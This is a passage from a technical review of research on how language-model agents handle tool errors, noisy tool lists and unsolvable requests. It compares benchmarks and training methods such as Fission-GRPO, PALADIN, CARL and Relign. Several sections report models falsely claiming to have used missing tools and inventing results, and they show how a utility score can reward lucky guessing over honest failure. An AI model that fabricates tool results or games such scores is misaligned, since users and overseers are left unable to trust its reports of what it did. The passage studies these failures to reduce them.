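| Reward | Information about cost or speed | The user wants a cheap option, and the tool with `_Budget` in its name has the higher listed price |
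| Transition | The response to a call | The model looks up the capital of Brazil and gets "HTTP 429 Too Many Requests" |

Reward noise alters the text that the model needs to read to pick the best tool, such as a price or a response time, and leaves the score that the model receives in training unchanged.

Many of these cases come from bug reports. In one, a user's typo ended up in the name of the tool the model called, and the application crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's software for building agents froze.

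### Where 21 models failed

The benchmark starts from 199 clean examples, drawn from five older benchmarks including RoTBench. It applies 22 types of noise to them, producing 3,522 corrupted examples. Four of the types are observation noise, and the other three kinds of noise have six types each. Zhou and colleagues ran 21 models on the corrupted examples. Most were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini.

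The measure of robustness is the gap between a model's accuracy on clean examples and its accuracy under noise. Observation noise lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 points. Action noise usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, transition noise by about 30 and reward noise by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter version had higher accuracy on clean examples than its 8-billion-parameter version (0.779 against 0.714), but lower accuracy after a tool error (0.383 against 0.418).

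The small effect of observation noise is consistent with the great damage that a few wrong letters did in RoTBench. Zhou and colleagues misspell the user's request, which a model can usually still understand, whereas RoTBench misspells the names of tools, which a model has to copy exactly.

The benchmark's design probably inflates the reward gap. Two of the six types of reward noise add a tool with an abbreviated name and mark it as the only correct answer. In one published case, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the list includes both `country_info.capital` and `cou_info.cap`. The user hasn't asked for a cheap or fast tool, so choosing the full name seems reasonable, but it scores zero. These two types make up 288 of the 696 reward cases, and no model got more than 22% right on either.

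### Training on noise

ToolRL, an earlier training method, applies GRPO to about 4,000 clean examples and scores each answer on its format, tool name and arguments. Zhou and colleagues kept its code and settings and changed only the examples. Their main version, ToolRL-DR-Full, uses only noisy examples, divided equally among 16 types of observation, action and reward noise. A second version, ToolRL-DR-Mixed, keeps about half of the examples clean.

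Neither version includes transition noise. A tool's error message appears only after the model has made a call, so a fixed set of examples with one answer each cannot include it. Any improvement in how the model handles tool errors must therefore come from training on other kinds of noise.

All four models in the table start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. For the gaps, lower is better.

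| Measure | Untrained | Trained on clean examples | Half noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.608 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.643 |
| Accuracy under noise | 0.390 | 0.404 | 0.461 | 0.463 |
| Observation gap | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| Action gap | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Reward gap | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.364 | 0.331 |
| Transition gap | 0.237 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.231 |

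Training on noisy data raised average accuracy under noise by 5.9 points. On clean examples, the clean-trained model got 127 of 199 right and the noise-trained model got 128. With so few examples, the margin of error on each score is about 6.5 points, so noisy training could reduce accuracy on clean examples by several points without this test detecting it.

The half-noisy model did almost as well as the all-noisy one. Zhou and colleagues argue that more noise in training leads to smaller gaps, but this holds only for reward noise. The half-noisy model had the largest observation gap of the four models, and its transition gap was almost the same as the all-noisy model's.

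Noise training did not help with tools that share a name. The action gap was 0.143 after clean training and 0.147 after noisy training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the model. The task itself may also be part of the difficulty, because a call identifies its tool by name. If two tools are both called `AddAgenda`, only the arguments can indicate which one the model is calling. An application can detect and rename duplicates before the model sees the list, which is simpler than training.

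### Reading the price instead of the name

Accuracy improved most on reward noise, rising from 18.8% to 31.2%. Most of this gain came from the four types without abbreviated names, where the model trained on clean data scored 27.5% and the one trained on noisy data scored 44.1%. On the two types with abbreviated names, accuracy rose only from 6.6% to 12.8%.

Since the training set contained the same six types of reward noise, the model may have learned to handle only those types. Zhou and colleagues checked this by training a model on observation and action noise alone. It got 23.0% of the reward cases right, 4.2 points more than the clean-trained model. Another model, trained on a set of the same size that included reward noise, got 30.3%. A bit more than a third of the gain therefore carried over from other kinds of noise, and the rest required training on misleading prices and speeds.

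Training on corrupted tool lists and queries makes a model somewhat more cautious in general, but it helps much more with the specific kinds of errors in the training data. It therefore offers less protection against problems that developers have not foreseen.

### Retrying after an error

In the transition tests, the model makes its first call and receives an error message instead of a result. It then gets one more turn and earns full credit if it makes the correct call, even if that call is identical to the one that just failed.

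In one test case, a user asks for an account balance and supplies the necessary token. The clean-trained model calls `QueryBalance` correctly, but the call times out. The model then asks the user for the token again instead of retrying the call, and scores zero. In the version without the timeout, the model writes the correct call but also states that the balance is $1,000, before any tool can have replied. The benchmark counts this as a success because it checks only the call.

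Zhou and colleagues think that noisy training makes a model more persistent. To support this, they sort the failures into wrong calls and omitted calls, where the model writes text without a readable call. There are 1,194 cases, one for each combination of 199 examples and six types of error.

| Outcome after the error | Trained on clean examples | Trained on noisy examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
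| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Omitted call | 380 | 240 |

The noise-trained model omitted the call in 140 fewer cases, which gave 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. Omitted calls fell from 47.0% of failures to 34.2%, so the share of wrong calls rose from 53.0% to 65.8%, though their number rose by much less. After an error, 52% of the model's calls were correct, up from 47%, so it was not just repeating itself blindly.

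Whether this is an improvement depends on the tool. An extra wrong call to a weather service does little harm, and most users would accept 34 of them in return for 106 more correct answers. But a payment may go through even though its confirmation times out, and a model that retries then pays twice. The benchmark can't measure this harm because it never runs the second call.

It also rewards models for repeating calls that would normally fail again. For example, one of its error messages is for invalid or expired credentials. A sensible model would tell the user about this error, but only repeating the same call earns credit.

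### Repairing the damage from clean training

Zhou and colleagues report that noisy training reduced the transition gap by about 27%, from 0.315 to 0.231. But the untrained model's gap was already 0.237, so judged by the gap alone, noisy training only brought the model back to about where it started.

The gap is a poor basis for comparing these models, though, because it depends on clean accuracy as well. Subtracting it from clean accuracy gives the accuracy after a tool error:

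- untrained: 0.608 − 0.237 = 0.371
- after clean training: 0.638 − 0.315 = 0.323
- after noisy training: 0.643 − 0.231 = 0.412

Clean training therefore made the model worse at handling errors, by 4.8 points. Noisy training scored 8.9 points above clean training, but only 4.1 points above the original model. Of the 106 additional correct calls compared with clean training, 57 make up for what clean training had lost and 49 are a gain over the original model.

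The accuracy for each type of error shows where those 49 come from. The table gives the number of correct calls out of 199.

| Error | Untrained | Trained on clean examples | Trained on noisy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Too many requests | 38 | 14 | 38 |
| Invalid credentials | 39 | 21 | 43 |
| Server error | 79 | 67 | 94 |
| Unreadable response | 108 | 113 | 118 |
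| Response in the wrong format | 71 | 76 | 90 |

For timeouts and excess requests, noisy training only repaired the damage. Nearly all of the new successes came after server errors and responses that were unreadable or in the wrong format. Even the noise-trained model's lead over the untrained one is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues test whether the noise-trained model differs significantly from the clean-trained one but not from the untrained one, and the 1,194 cases reuse the same 199 requests.

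Two other models also became less accurate after an error when trained on clean examples, which makes the harm from clean training more credible. ToolRL raised the clean accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.573 to 0.704 but lowered its accuracy after an error from 0.368 to 0.325. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 0.518 to 0.628 on clean examples and slipped from 0.343 to 0.332 after errors. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples was far worse. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained this way scored 0.598 on clean inputs but only about 0.02 after an error, as it had learned to make a first call but almost nothing about what to do next.

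It is less clear why noisy examples would prevent this harm, since they contain no tool errors either. One explanation is persistence, and another is that varied examples make it harder for the model to settle into a fixed routine, so it keeps more of its original ability to respond to surprises. Zhou and colleagues sorted only the failures of the two trained models. Sorting the untrained model's failures in the same way would help to decide between these explanations, because if that model already retried often, noisy training mostly preserved a habit.

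### From one retry to longer tasks

A single retry is an easy test of persistence. When the timeout could recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues did not report this test for the noise-trained model, so it may not persist beyond the first error.

The training comparison also uses only one small model, with a single run for each mixture of examples. Another team had trained and released the clean version, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the result. Nobody has yet shown that the recipe works at 14 or 32 billion parameters. The benchmark has no separate category for calls to nonexistent tools, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.

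Longer tasks take more judgement than just repeating a failed call. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, point out that a model that retries indiscriminately can look robust if the fault happens to disappear. They therefore trained a model on customer-service conversations with three kinds of failure, in which the original tool would work again, the model had to switch to another tool, or no tool could finish the task. This training raised success with failing tools from 20.1% to 26.4% on 402 new tasks, while success with reliable tools barely changed, from 64.3% to 64.5%.

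## Training the model to recover from a failed call

Noise training made a small model more likely to retry after an error. A retry helps if the service failed, but if the call itself is wrong, the same call will fail again. Recovery training teaches the model to read the error message when a call fails and repair the call.

Suppose the model responds to the Paris query by calling `get_weather` with `city` set to "Paris" and `units` set to "celsius". The schema has no `city` argument, so the application returns "ERROR: unknown argument 'city'; required argument 'location' is missing". The model should now call `get_weather` with `location` set to "Paris" and `units` unchanged.

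Small models are often bad at recovering from a failed call. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports how often models completed a task after at least one failed call. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in more than 50% of cases, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B in about 20%. Smaller models tended to repeat invalid calls until the conversation broke down.

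### Why a low score teaches so little

In plain GRPO, a call that uses `city` instead of `location` gets a low score, which makes `city` less likely next time but doesn't show the model that `location` would work. If every sampled call uses `city`, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. If only some do, the low score also makes any sound reasoning before the mistake less likely. And if the attempt ends once the call is scored, the model never practises responding to an error.

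Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover from an error if training attempts continue after the error occurs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on long tasks. They then inserted a wrong step and let the trained and untrained models continue from the same point. The trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, and the untrained model completed 22.9%. In a simple grid game, the figures were 51.3% and 38.6%. In this kind of training, though, the model practises recovery only when it happens to make a mistake with enough turns left to fix it.

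### How Fission-GRPO works

Fission-GRPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives the model practice at recovering from errors by turning each failed call into a new training problem. Its training set has only 630 examples, each pairing a conversation so far with the correct next call.

In the first stage, the model writes eight answers to each example and learns from them by ordinary GRPO. The score combines format, length and correctness, with more weight on format early in training and on correctness later. Correctness is

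½ × (1 for the right tool, 0 for a wrong one) + ½ × (average match of the arguments),

where the match measures how much of the text of an argument's value agrees with the correct value. If a missing argument counts as no match, the call with `city` scores ½ + ½ × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

The second stage collects the failures, which include every call with invalid formatting or a correctness below 1, so the call with `city` counts as a failure even though it scored 0.75. Each failure needs an error message, but no tool has run to produce one. A fixed rule supplies the message for broken formatting, and an error simulator writes the rest. The simulator is a separate 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 2,000 messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. It receives the conversation, the tool list, the failed call and the correct call. It is instructed to write one or two sentences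 in the style of a real system, beginning with "ERROR:" and mentioning names or values from the failed call.

The original conversation, the failed call and the error message together form a new training problem. This problem goes on top of a stack, and the model trains on the newest problems first because it may have improved since its older mistakes and no longer make them.

In the third stage, the model writes a new group of answers to the new problem. Training scores these against the same correct call and compares them only with each other. Suppose that all eight original answers used `city`, which gave plain GRPO no training signal. After the error message, six answers use `location` and score 1 for correctness, while two repeat `city` and score 0.75. The average is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.108. If the answers are otherwise equal, the six repairs each get an advantage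 of about +0.58 and the two repetitions about −1.73, so the model learns to change the argument name after this kind of message.

### Results with generic and simulated messages

To test whether the wording of the message matters, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which every failure produced the same text. This text was an instruction to check the format, tool name and arguments, and it didn't identify the error. The table gives the percentage of BFCL multi-turn tasks each model completed.

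| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80 | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.37 | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75 | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

Most of the gain over plain GRPO depends on the error messages being specific. The scores in each of the benchmark's four categories are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 tasks per category and 800 in all. If so, the smallest model solved only five more tasks when trained with the generic message, which could be chance, and another 21 when trained with the simulated messages. The generic message helped at all three model sizes, though, so practice with failed calls probably has some value of its own.

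For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of tasks completed after an error rose by an average of 5.7 points. Success without any error also rose, by 1.75 points, so recovery improved without reducing accuracy on the first attempt.

The extra practice takes extra computation, which alone might explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave plain GRPO the same number of training updates as Fission-GRPO. With 432 updates, plain GRPO scored 41.75 and Fission-GRPO scored 46.75. With 312 updates, the scores were 43.75 and 46.12. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the simulator, which is four times the size of the model being trained.

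Other improvements to GRPO come fairly close to Fission-GRPO. Dr.GRPO, which changes how the scores are normalised, reached 44.88 on BFCL with the 8-billion-parameter model. It beat Fission-GRPO on two of five sets of customer-service tasks and trailed it on the other three.

In one published case, a model must search `log.txt` for a keyword after moving it into a folder called `archive`. The search fails because the file is no longer in the current folder. The model trained with plain GRPO guesses a path, fails again, and then invents a `path` argument for the `ls` tool, which lists files. The model trained with Fission-GRPO recovers by calling `find` to locate the file and then completing the search.

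### Did the simulator give away the answer?

The simulator has access to the correct call, so its message could contain the answer. The model would then practise copying from messages more helpful than real ones.

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate from 1 to 5 how well 400 messages avoided such leaks. The average was 4.88 for the kinds of tools the simulator had trained on and 4.83 for two new kinds. Two human annotators then checked 100 messages and judged 96% of them free of leaks. They agreed substantially, with a Cohen's κ (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.71.

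However, the paper's standard for a leak seems lenient. Its example of a message that reveals nothing is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which contains the value the model needs. Such a message is plausible, since real services sometimes list the values they accept, but it leaves the model little to work out. The benchmark uses its own error messages, so leaks in training can't directly inflate the test scores.

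A greater difference from real use is that the simulator writes an error for every call that doesn't match the correct one. If the model guesses New York for a user who never named a city, the simulator returns an error, while a real weather service would return the weather for New York. The model therefore practises repairing this mistake only after a warning that it may not receive in deployment.

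### Practising on real failures

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulated messages by saving the computer's state after a failed attempt. The model works in a Linux terminal, where a failed attempt may leave behind half-written files or wrong settings. In training, the model is told that its last attempt failed and makes 16 attempts to finish the job from the restored state. A test of the finished work determines each attempt's score.

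On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 20.2% of tasks before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's recoveries raised this to 25.8%. Standard GRPO reached 28.0%, and GRPO with recovery practice reached 34.8%. Xie and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The model recovered most often from misused commands, but it recovered from at most 32% of errors in each of the four other categories, which included bad planning and inadequate testing. A misused command usually produces an error message, while a bad plan may run without one.

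### PALADIN: recovery from written examples

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) teach recovery by supervised fine-tuning. They insert failures such as timeouts, malformed results and rejected credentials into tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use examples. A program cuts each record off at the first failure, and GPT-5 writes the rest, marking the corrective steps with the label "Recovery:". About 80% of the 50,000 or so records in the final set contain failures, and the other 20% run cleanly to preserve ordinary tool use. Training counts the tokens after a "Recovery:" label twice, so they influence the model more.

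The examples teach different responses to different errors. After a malformed request, the model should check the tool's documentation and correct the call. After a server error, it should wait and retry, waiting longer each time. If its credentials are invalid, it should stop and report the problem, although Zhou and colleagues' benchmark gives credit only for repeating the call.

When PALADIN meets an error in use, it also looks up the most similar case in a list of more than 55 failures and follows the recommended repair. The table shows the percentage of failures from which each version recovered. The second column gives results for a baseline in which a critic model picks repairs from a prepared list, without PALADIN's training.

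| Model | Trained on successful runs only | Critic with a list of repairs | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

The lookup accounts for a large part of PALADIN's success. Without it, PALADIN recovers less often than the critic baseline with all four models, and with Llama it does no better than a model trained only on successful runs. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit from a good list of errors and repairs without any training, although combining the list with training works best.

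GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the answers, following guidelines that named the expected repairs. This setup favours a model that has learned to respond as GPT-5 would. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that PALADIN handles errors that were absent from its training data, but their recovery rates for that test are identical to those in their main results, so the test adds little independent evidence.

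The paper doesn't show whether PALADIN's training makes a model worse at clean tasks, because it gives no separate score for the ones in its test set. On average across the test set, PALADIN took about 3.2 steps per task with Gemma, compared with 2.1 for the original model, but slightly fewer steps than the original with Qwen. Some of the extra steps are recoveries that the original model never attempted, so they don't show whether PALADIN takes unnecessary steps when nothing has gone wrong.

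### When a tool returns something useless

A tool can also fail by returning an empty or irrelevant result. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) tested this with models trained by CARL, a reinforcement learning method that scores the parts of an answer separately. They chose 200 questions that the untrained model could at least sometimes answer from memory, forced the trained models to search anyway, and replaced the search results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

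| Search result | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Empty | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| A passage about something else | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Garbled text | 78.0 | 69.5 |

Even garbled text cost the larger model only 7.5 points and the smaller one 8.

CARL divides each answer with a search into three segments. The model writes the query, then extracts what it needs from the result, and finally gives its answer. A critic, which is a small network attached to the model, estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each boundary. For the first two segments, the credit is the change in that estimate:

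credit for a segment = estimate after it − estimate before it.

For the last segment, the outcome replaces the later estimate, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the critic estimates a 0.70 chance of a correct final answer before a search. The search returns an irrelevant passage and the estimate drops to 0.60, so the query gets a score of −0.10. If the model notes that the passage is no help, the estimate may recover to 0.72, and the extraction gets +0.12. If it copies a misleading name from the passage, the estimate may fall to 0.35, and the extraction gets −0.25. The copying gets this negative score even if the final answer turns out to be right, whereas a single score for the whole answer would then reward it along with every other step.

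The critic makes frequent errors. Its estimate rose after 79.4% of successful extractions and fell in 72.1% of cases where the model lost an answer the search had found. Training can still work if these errors average out over many examples.

The test does not show that segment credit caused the resistance to bad results, because Kumar and colleagues tested only one trained model of each size and no model trained another way. CARL also deletes the raw search result once the model has written its extract, so garbled text disappears before the final answer, which could help under any scoring method. The model could also often answer the test questions without the tool. Discarding a garbled result would not let it answer a question that depends on the tool, such as today's temperature in Paris.

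### What recovery cannot undo

To recover from a failed call, a model must first notice that something is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into 24 tasks and ran six models on them. The models treated explicit errors, such as a rejected argument name, as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so some of the detections in trials with faults were probably false alarms. Asking one pair of models to check every result made no difference.

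A wrong argument can make a call to an ordinary commercial service fail without an error. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a database for people by seniority and company size. With the size written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as when they left the size out. The service had apparently ignored the badly formatted range. Both responses reported success, so a model trained to repair calls after an error would have received no error to act on.

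Training that rewards the final outcome may also make individual steps worse. Zhu and colleagues found that, without an inserted error, their trained model chose a better next step than the untrained one in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid-game situations. On BFCL, they gave each model eight attempts per task and counted the tasks it solved at least once. With up to 24 turns per attempt, the trained model solved 30.2% and the untrained one 26.4%. With up to six, they solved 2.5% and 3.0%. Varying the turn limit during training raised the trained model's scores to 30.8% and 8.5%, probably because training no longer guaranteed it enough turns for repairs. Worse individual steps matter most with tools that move money or change databases, where the first call may do the damage.

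Dropping a bad call from a model's context does not reverse the call's effects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for exactly restoring the state before the call. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email delivered to the wrong address fails the last condition because an outsider has received it.

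Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools from 20 servers. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. One author later checked some of the labels across all classes, largely by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the ratings matched only about half of the labels checked. Even a technically perfect reversal can do harm. In one of their database experiments, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the original state but also erased a row added to the table since then.

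## Training the model to decline a call, and what it costs

An agent cannot undo every bad call, so it must sometimes recognise in advance that it should not make one. Developers can train this abstention by giving a model requests that its tools cannot serve and teaching it to report the problem or ask a question. The model may then also decline requests it could have handled. Xu and colleagues trained three small models to decline and found that the models also completed more tasks. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tried a similar repair on a model trained to reason. The repair erased almost half of the gain in task score that the model had made through reinforcement learning, and they concluded that such a loss is unavoidable.

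### How Relign adds alternatives to a call

A model that has only learned to make calls will invent a city when a user asks about the weather without naming one. Relign, a method from Xu and colleagues, adds two actions. With `TalkToUser`, the model asks the user for missing information. With `ChangeTools`, it reports that the available tools do not suit the task and requests others.

The first of two training stages is supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 tasks from ToolBench. Xu and colleagues left 4,000 unchanged. In 3,000 they swapped the tools for unsuitable ones, so the right response was `ChangeTools`, and in the other 3,000 they removed details the call needed, so the right response was `TalkToUser`. Declining is thus correct in 60% of the examples, whereas Hammer kept that share to about 10% to protect the accuracy of its calls.

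The second stage is preference training. The model works through the same tasks and writes ten responses at each step. GPT-4o sorts these into correct calls, hallucinated calls and the two declining actions, and the researchers build three kinds of pair from them:

- a correct call is better than declining;
- declining is better than a hallucinated call;
- a correct call is better than a hallucinated call.

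Without the first kind of pair, a model could satisfy the second by declining everything. For the complete Paris query, the first kind teaches the model to call `get_weather` instead of asking which city the user means. The pairs come from the model's own responses, so it learns from its own mistakes. This stage produced 14,000 to 19,000 pairs per model.

### Fewer hallucinated calls, and more tasks completed

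The test set's 958 tasks consist of 348 solvable tasks, the same 348 with unsuitable tools, and 262 with missing details. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o for comparison. StepTool is an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards individual steps. The utility score combines task success, hallucinations and the number of calls, and its maximum is normally 20.

| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Reliable pass rate (%) | Utility |
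|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ordinary calls | 50.8 | 65.3 | 9.4 |
| with StepTool | 52.9 | 65.7 | 9.5 |
| with Relign's supervised stage only | 23.4 | 69.6 | 11.2 |
| with preference training only | 46.1 | 66.3 | 10.6 |
| with both kinds of training at once | 17.7 | 73.7 | 12.0 |
| with full Relign, one stage after the other | 14.6 | 77.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 74.8 | 13.4 |

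Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. Preference training alone achieved little, probably because a model that never declines a call produces no declining responses to reward. The other two models improved similarly, with hallucination rates falling from 56.5% to 18.3% for ToolLLaMA and from 49.2% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Their reliable pass rates rose by 6.6 and 7.9 points respectively. ToolLLaMA's calls per task also fell from 3.7 to 0.9.

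Llama's reliable pass rate rose by 11.9 points. Of these, 5.1 came from passing more tasks, as its ordinary pass rate rose from 82.6% to 87.7%. The other 6.8 came from having fewer successes that relied on something invented.

Most of the models pass more than 80% of the tasks, although only 36% of the tasks are solvable, so a correct refusal evidently counts as a pass. This scoring favours cautious models. Xu and colleagues do report gains on all three groups of tasks, including the solvable ones, but in a chart without exact figures.

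The test also closely resembles the training. Both use ToolBench tasks that the researchers altered in the same two ways, and in both about six in ten tasks call for declining. GPT-4o judged the responses in both training and testing, so a model would benefit both times from learning GPT-4o's particular standards.

APIBench, which covers machine learning libraries, is a better test of whether declining makes a model less capable, because Relign did not train on it. With the right documentation in the prompt, Llama's hallucination rate on its three parts fell from 9.3%, 10.4% and 7.8% to 6.5%, 7.7% and 3.2%. Its call accuracy rose by about two or three points on each. These gains are small, and Qi and colleagues later tested Relign under harder conditions by changing the tool list, but there is no sign in these results that learning to decline made the model worse at calling tools.

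More training on ordinary calls did not have the same effect. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 5,000, the reliable pass rate increased, but the hallucination rate stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models did better on both measures. With the same 5,000 examples, hallucinations fell noticeably as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

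### What the utility score rewards

Xu and colleagues rank a success above an honest failure, and an honest failure above a hallucinated result. Their utility score should follow this order. It is

utility = task reward − penalty for extra calls − penalty for hallucination.

The task reward is 20 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each call beyond the number needed costs 1 point, up to a limit of 10, and a hallucination costs 10. The number needed is one for a solvable task and none for an unsolvable one. On a solvable task, this gives:

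| What the model does | Task reward | Extra calls | Hallucination | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one correct call and succeeds | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Makes one hallucinated call and still passes | 20 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Makes one correct call, then admits failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes one hallucinated call and fails | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The score matches the ranking only when the hallucinated call leads to a failure. If the model invents an identifier and the grader accepts the answer, the model gets 10 points, while an honest failure gets none. This reverses the ranking, and such cases were common in Llama's results before Relign.

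An agent can sometimes maximise this score by guessing. If an invented argument passes with probability *q*, guessing has an expected utility of 20*q* − 10, which is better than the zero for an honest failure whenever *q* is above one half. The reliable pass rate doesn't fully follow the ranking either, since it gives no credit for either a hallucinated success or an honest failure. A simple correction to the utility score would be to withhold the 20 points from any success that depends on a hallucinated call, so that it scores −10 and ranks below an honest failure.

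Another small flaw is that the formula as printed gives the model a bonus point for making no call on a solvable task, because it has made one fewer call than it needed.

These problems affect only the evaluation. Relign's preference pairs follow the intended ranking at each step, so its training doesn't reward lucky guesses. On unsolvable tasks, where a correct refusal counts as a pass and earns the full 20 points, the score also matches the intended ranking.

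### Requests that no tool can serve

Relign starts with models that have learned to make calls, while Yin and colleagues study models that have learned to reason before they act. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests for each of 296 tools but never gives the model a suitable tool. Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, so the right response is always to report that the tool is missing.

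In the no-tool test, the user names a tool but the tool list is empty. When one user asked for a restaurant's address using `get_restaurant_address`, Qwen2.5-7B replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

In the irrelevant-tool test, the model's only tool doesn't fit the request. For example, a user wants a vehicle to take a different highway, but the tool updates the vehicle's sensor calibration. One reasoning model's conclusion was that better calibration might help in choosing the route.

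Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted both direct answers and claims to have used a missing tool as hallucinations. The no-tool test therefore mostly measures false statements, including tool bypass. When a model writes a line of code that calls `transfer_money` in a plain reply, it misleads the user, but no money is transferred. The irrelevant-tool test is closer to a real hallucinated call, because the model writes a structured request that an application could run. However, its prompt includes an instruction to make function calls, qualified only by the words "if needed", which probably raises the rates for every model.

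### Training with and without a reasoning step

In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each need several tool calls. They followed ReCall, an existing training recipe in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They then repeated the training with the same data, rewards and settings but without the reasoning step.

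The original model hallucinated on 34.8% of the no-tool requests. The rate rose to 41.4% after training without reasoning and to 90.2% after training with reasoning. On the irrelevant-tool requests, it rose from 54.7% to 63.6% and 100%, respectively. On the no-tool requests, the increase after training without reasoning amounts to about 20 of the 296 requests, so chance may explain part of it, but the increase after training with reasoning is far too large for chance to explain.

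The model trained to reason also learned the task much better. Its reward on new SynTool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of having learned more. For each 0.01 gain in reward, hallucinations rose by 2.4 points with reasoning, compared with 1.1 without it. A fairer comparison would use the reasoning model from when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues could have made this comparison, since they saved a copy of the model every 100 steps.

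General damage to the model does not seem to be the cause. After ReCall training, its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where suitable tools are available, rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who saw only these results would have considered the training a success.

### Mathematics, larger models and thinking modes

To test whether the model had just learned from SynTool that every request needs a call, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Its accuracy at mathematics improved, but its hallucination rate still rose steadily on both tests. They published this result as a curve, without exact figures. After the mathematics training, one model tried to change a project's end date by calling `adjust_vehicle_route`.

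The same pattern appears in larger models. The table lists the ordinary version's figure first and the reasoning version's second.

| Model | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, separate versions | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, separate versions | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
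| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking (1T) | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

All twelve comparisons differ in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any single difference. The first two rows are the cleanest comparisons because the same weights produce both results, but on the no-tool test the difference for Qwen3-8B is only four requests. The jump from 34.8% to 90.2% is exceptional, and developers should not expect a similar increase from every reasoning model.

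Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by comparing each layer's activations before and after the mathematics training. Similarity (where 1 means identical) stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. This might suggest that training on one subject disturbs another, but the amount of change in activations doesn't explain how often a model hallucinates. The model trained on SynTool hallucinated on nearly everything, although its similarity fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the early layers for both tool requests and mathematics problems.

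### Two attempted repairs

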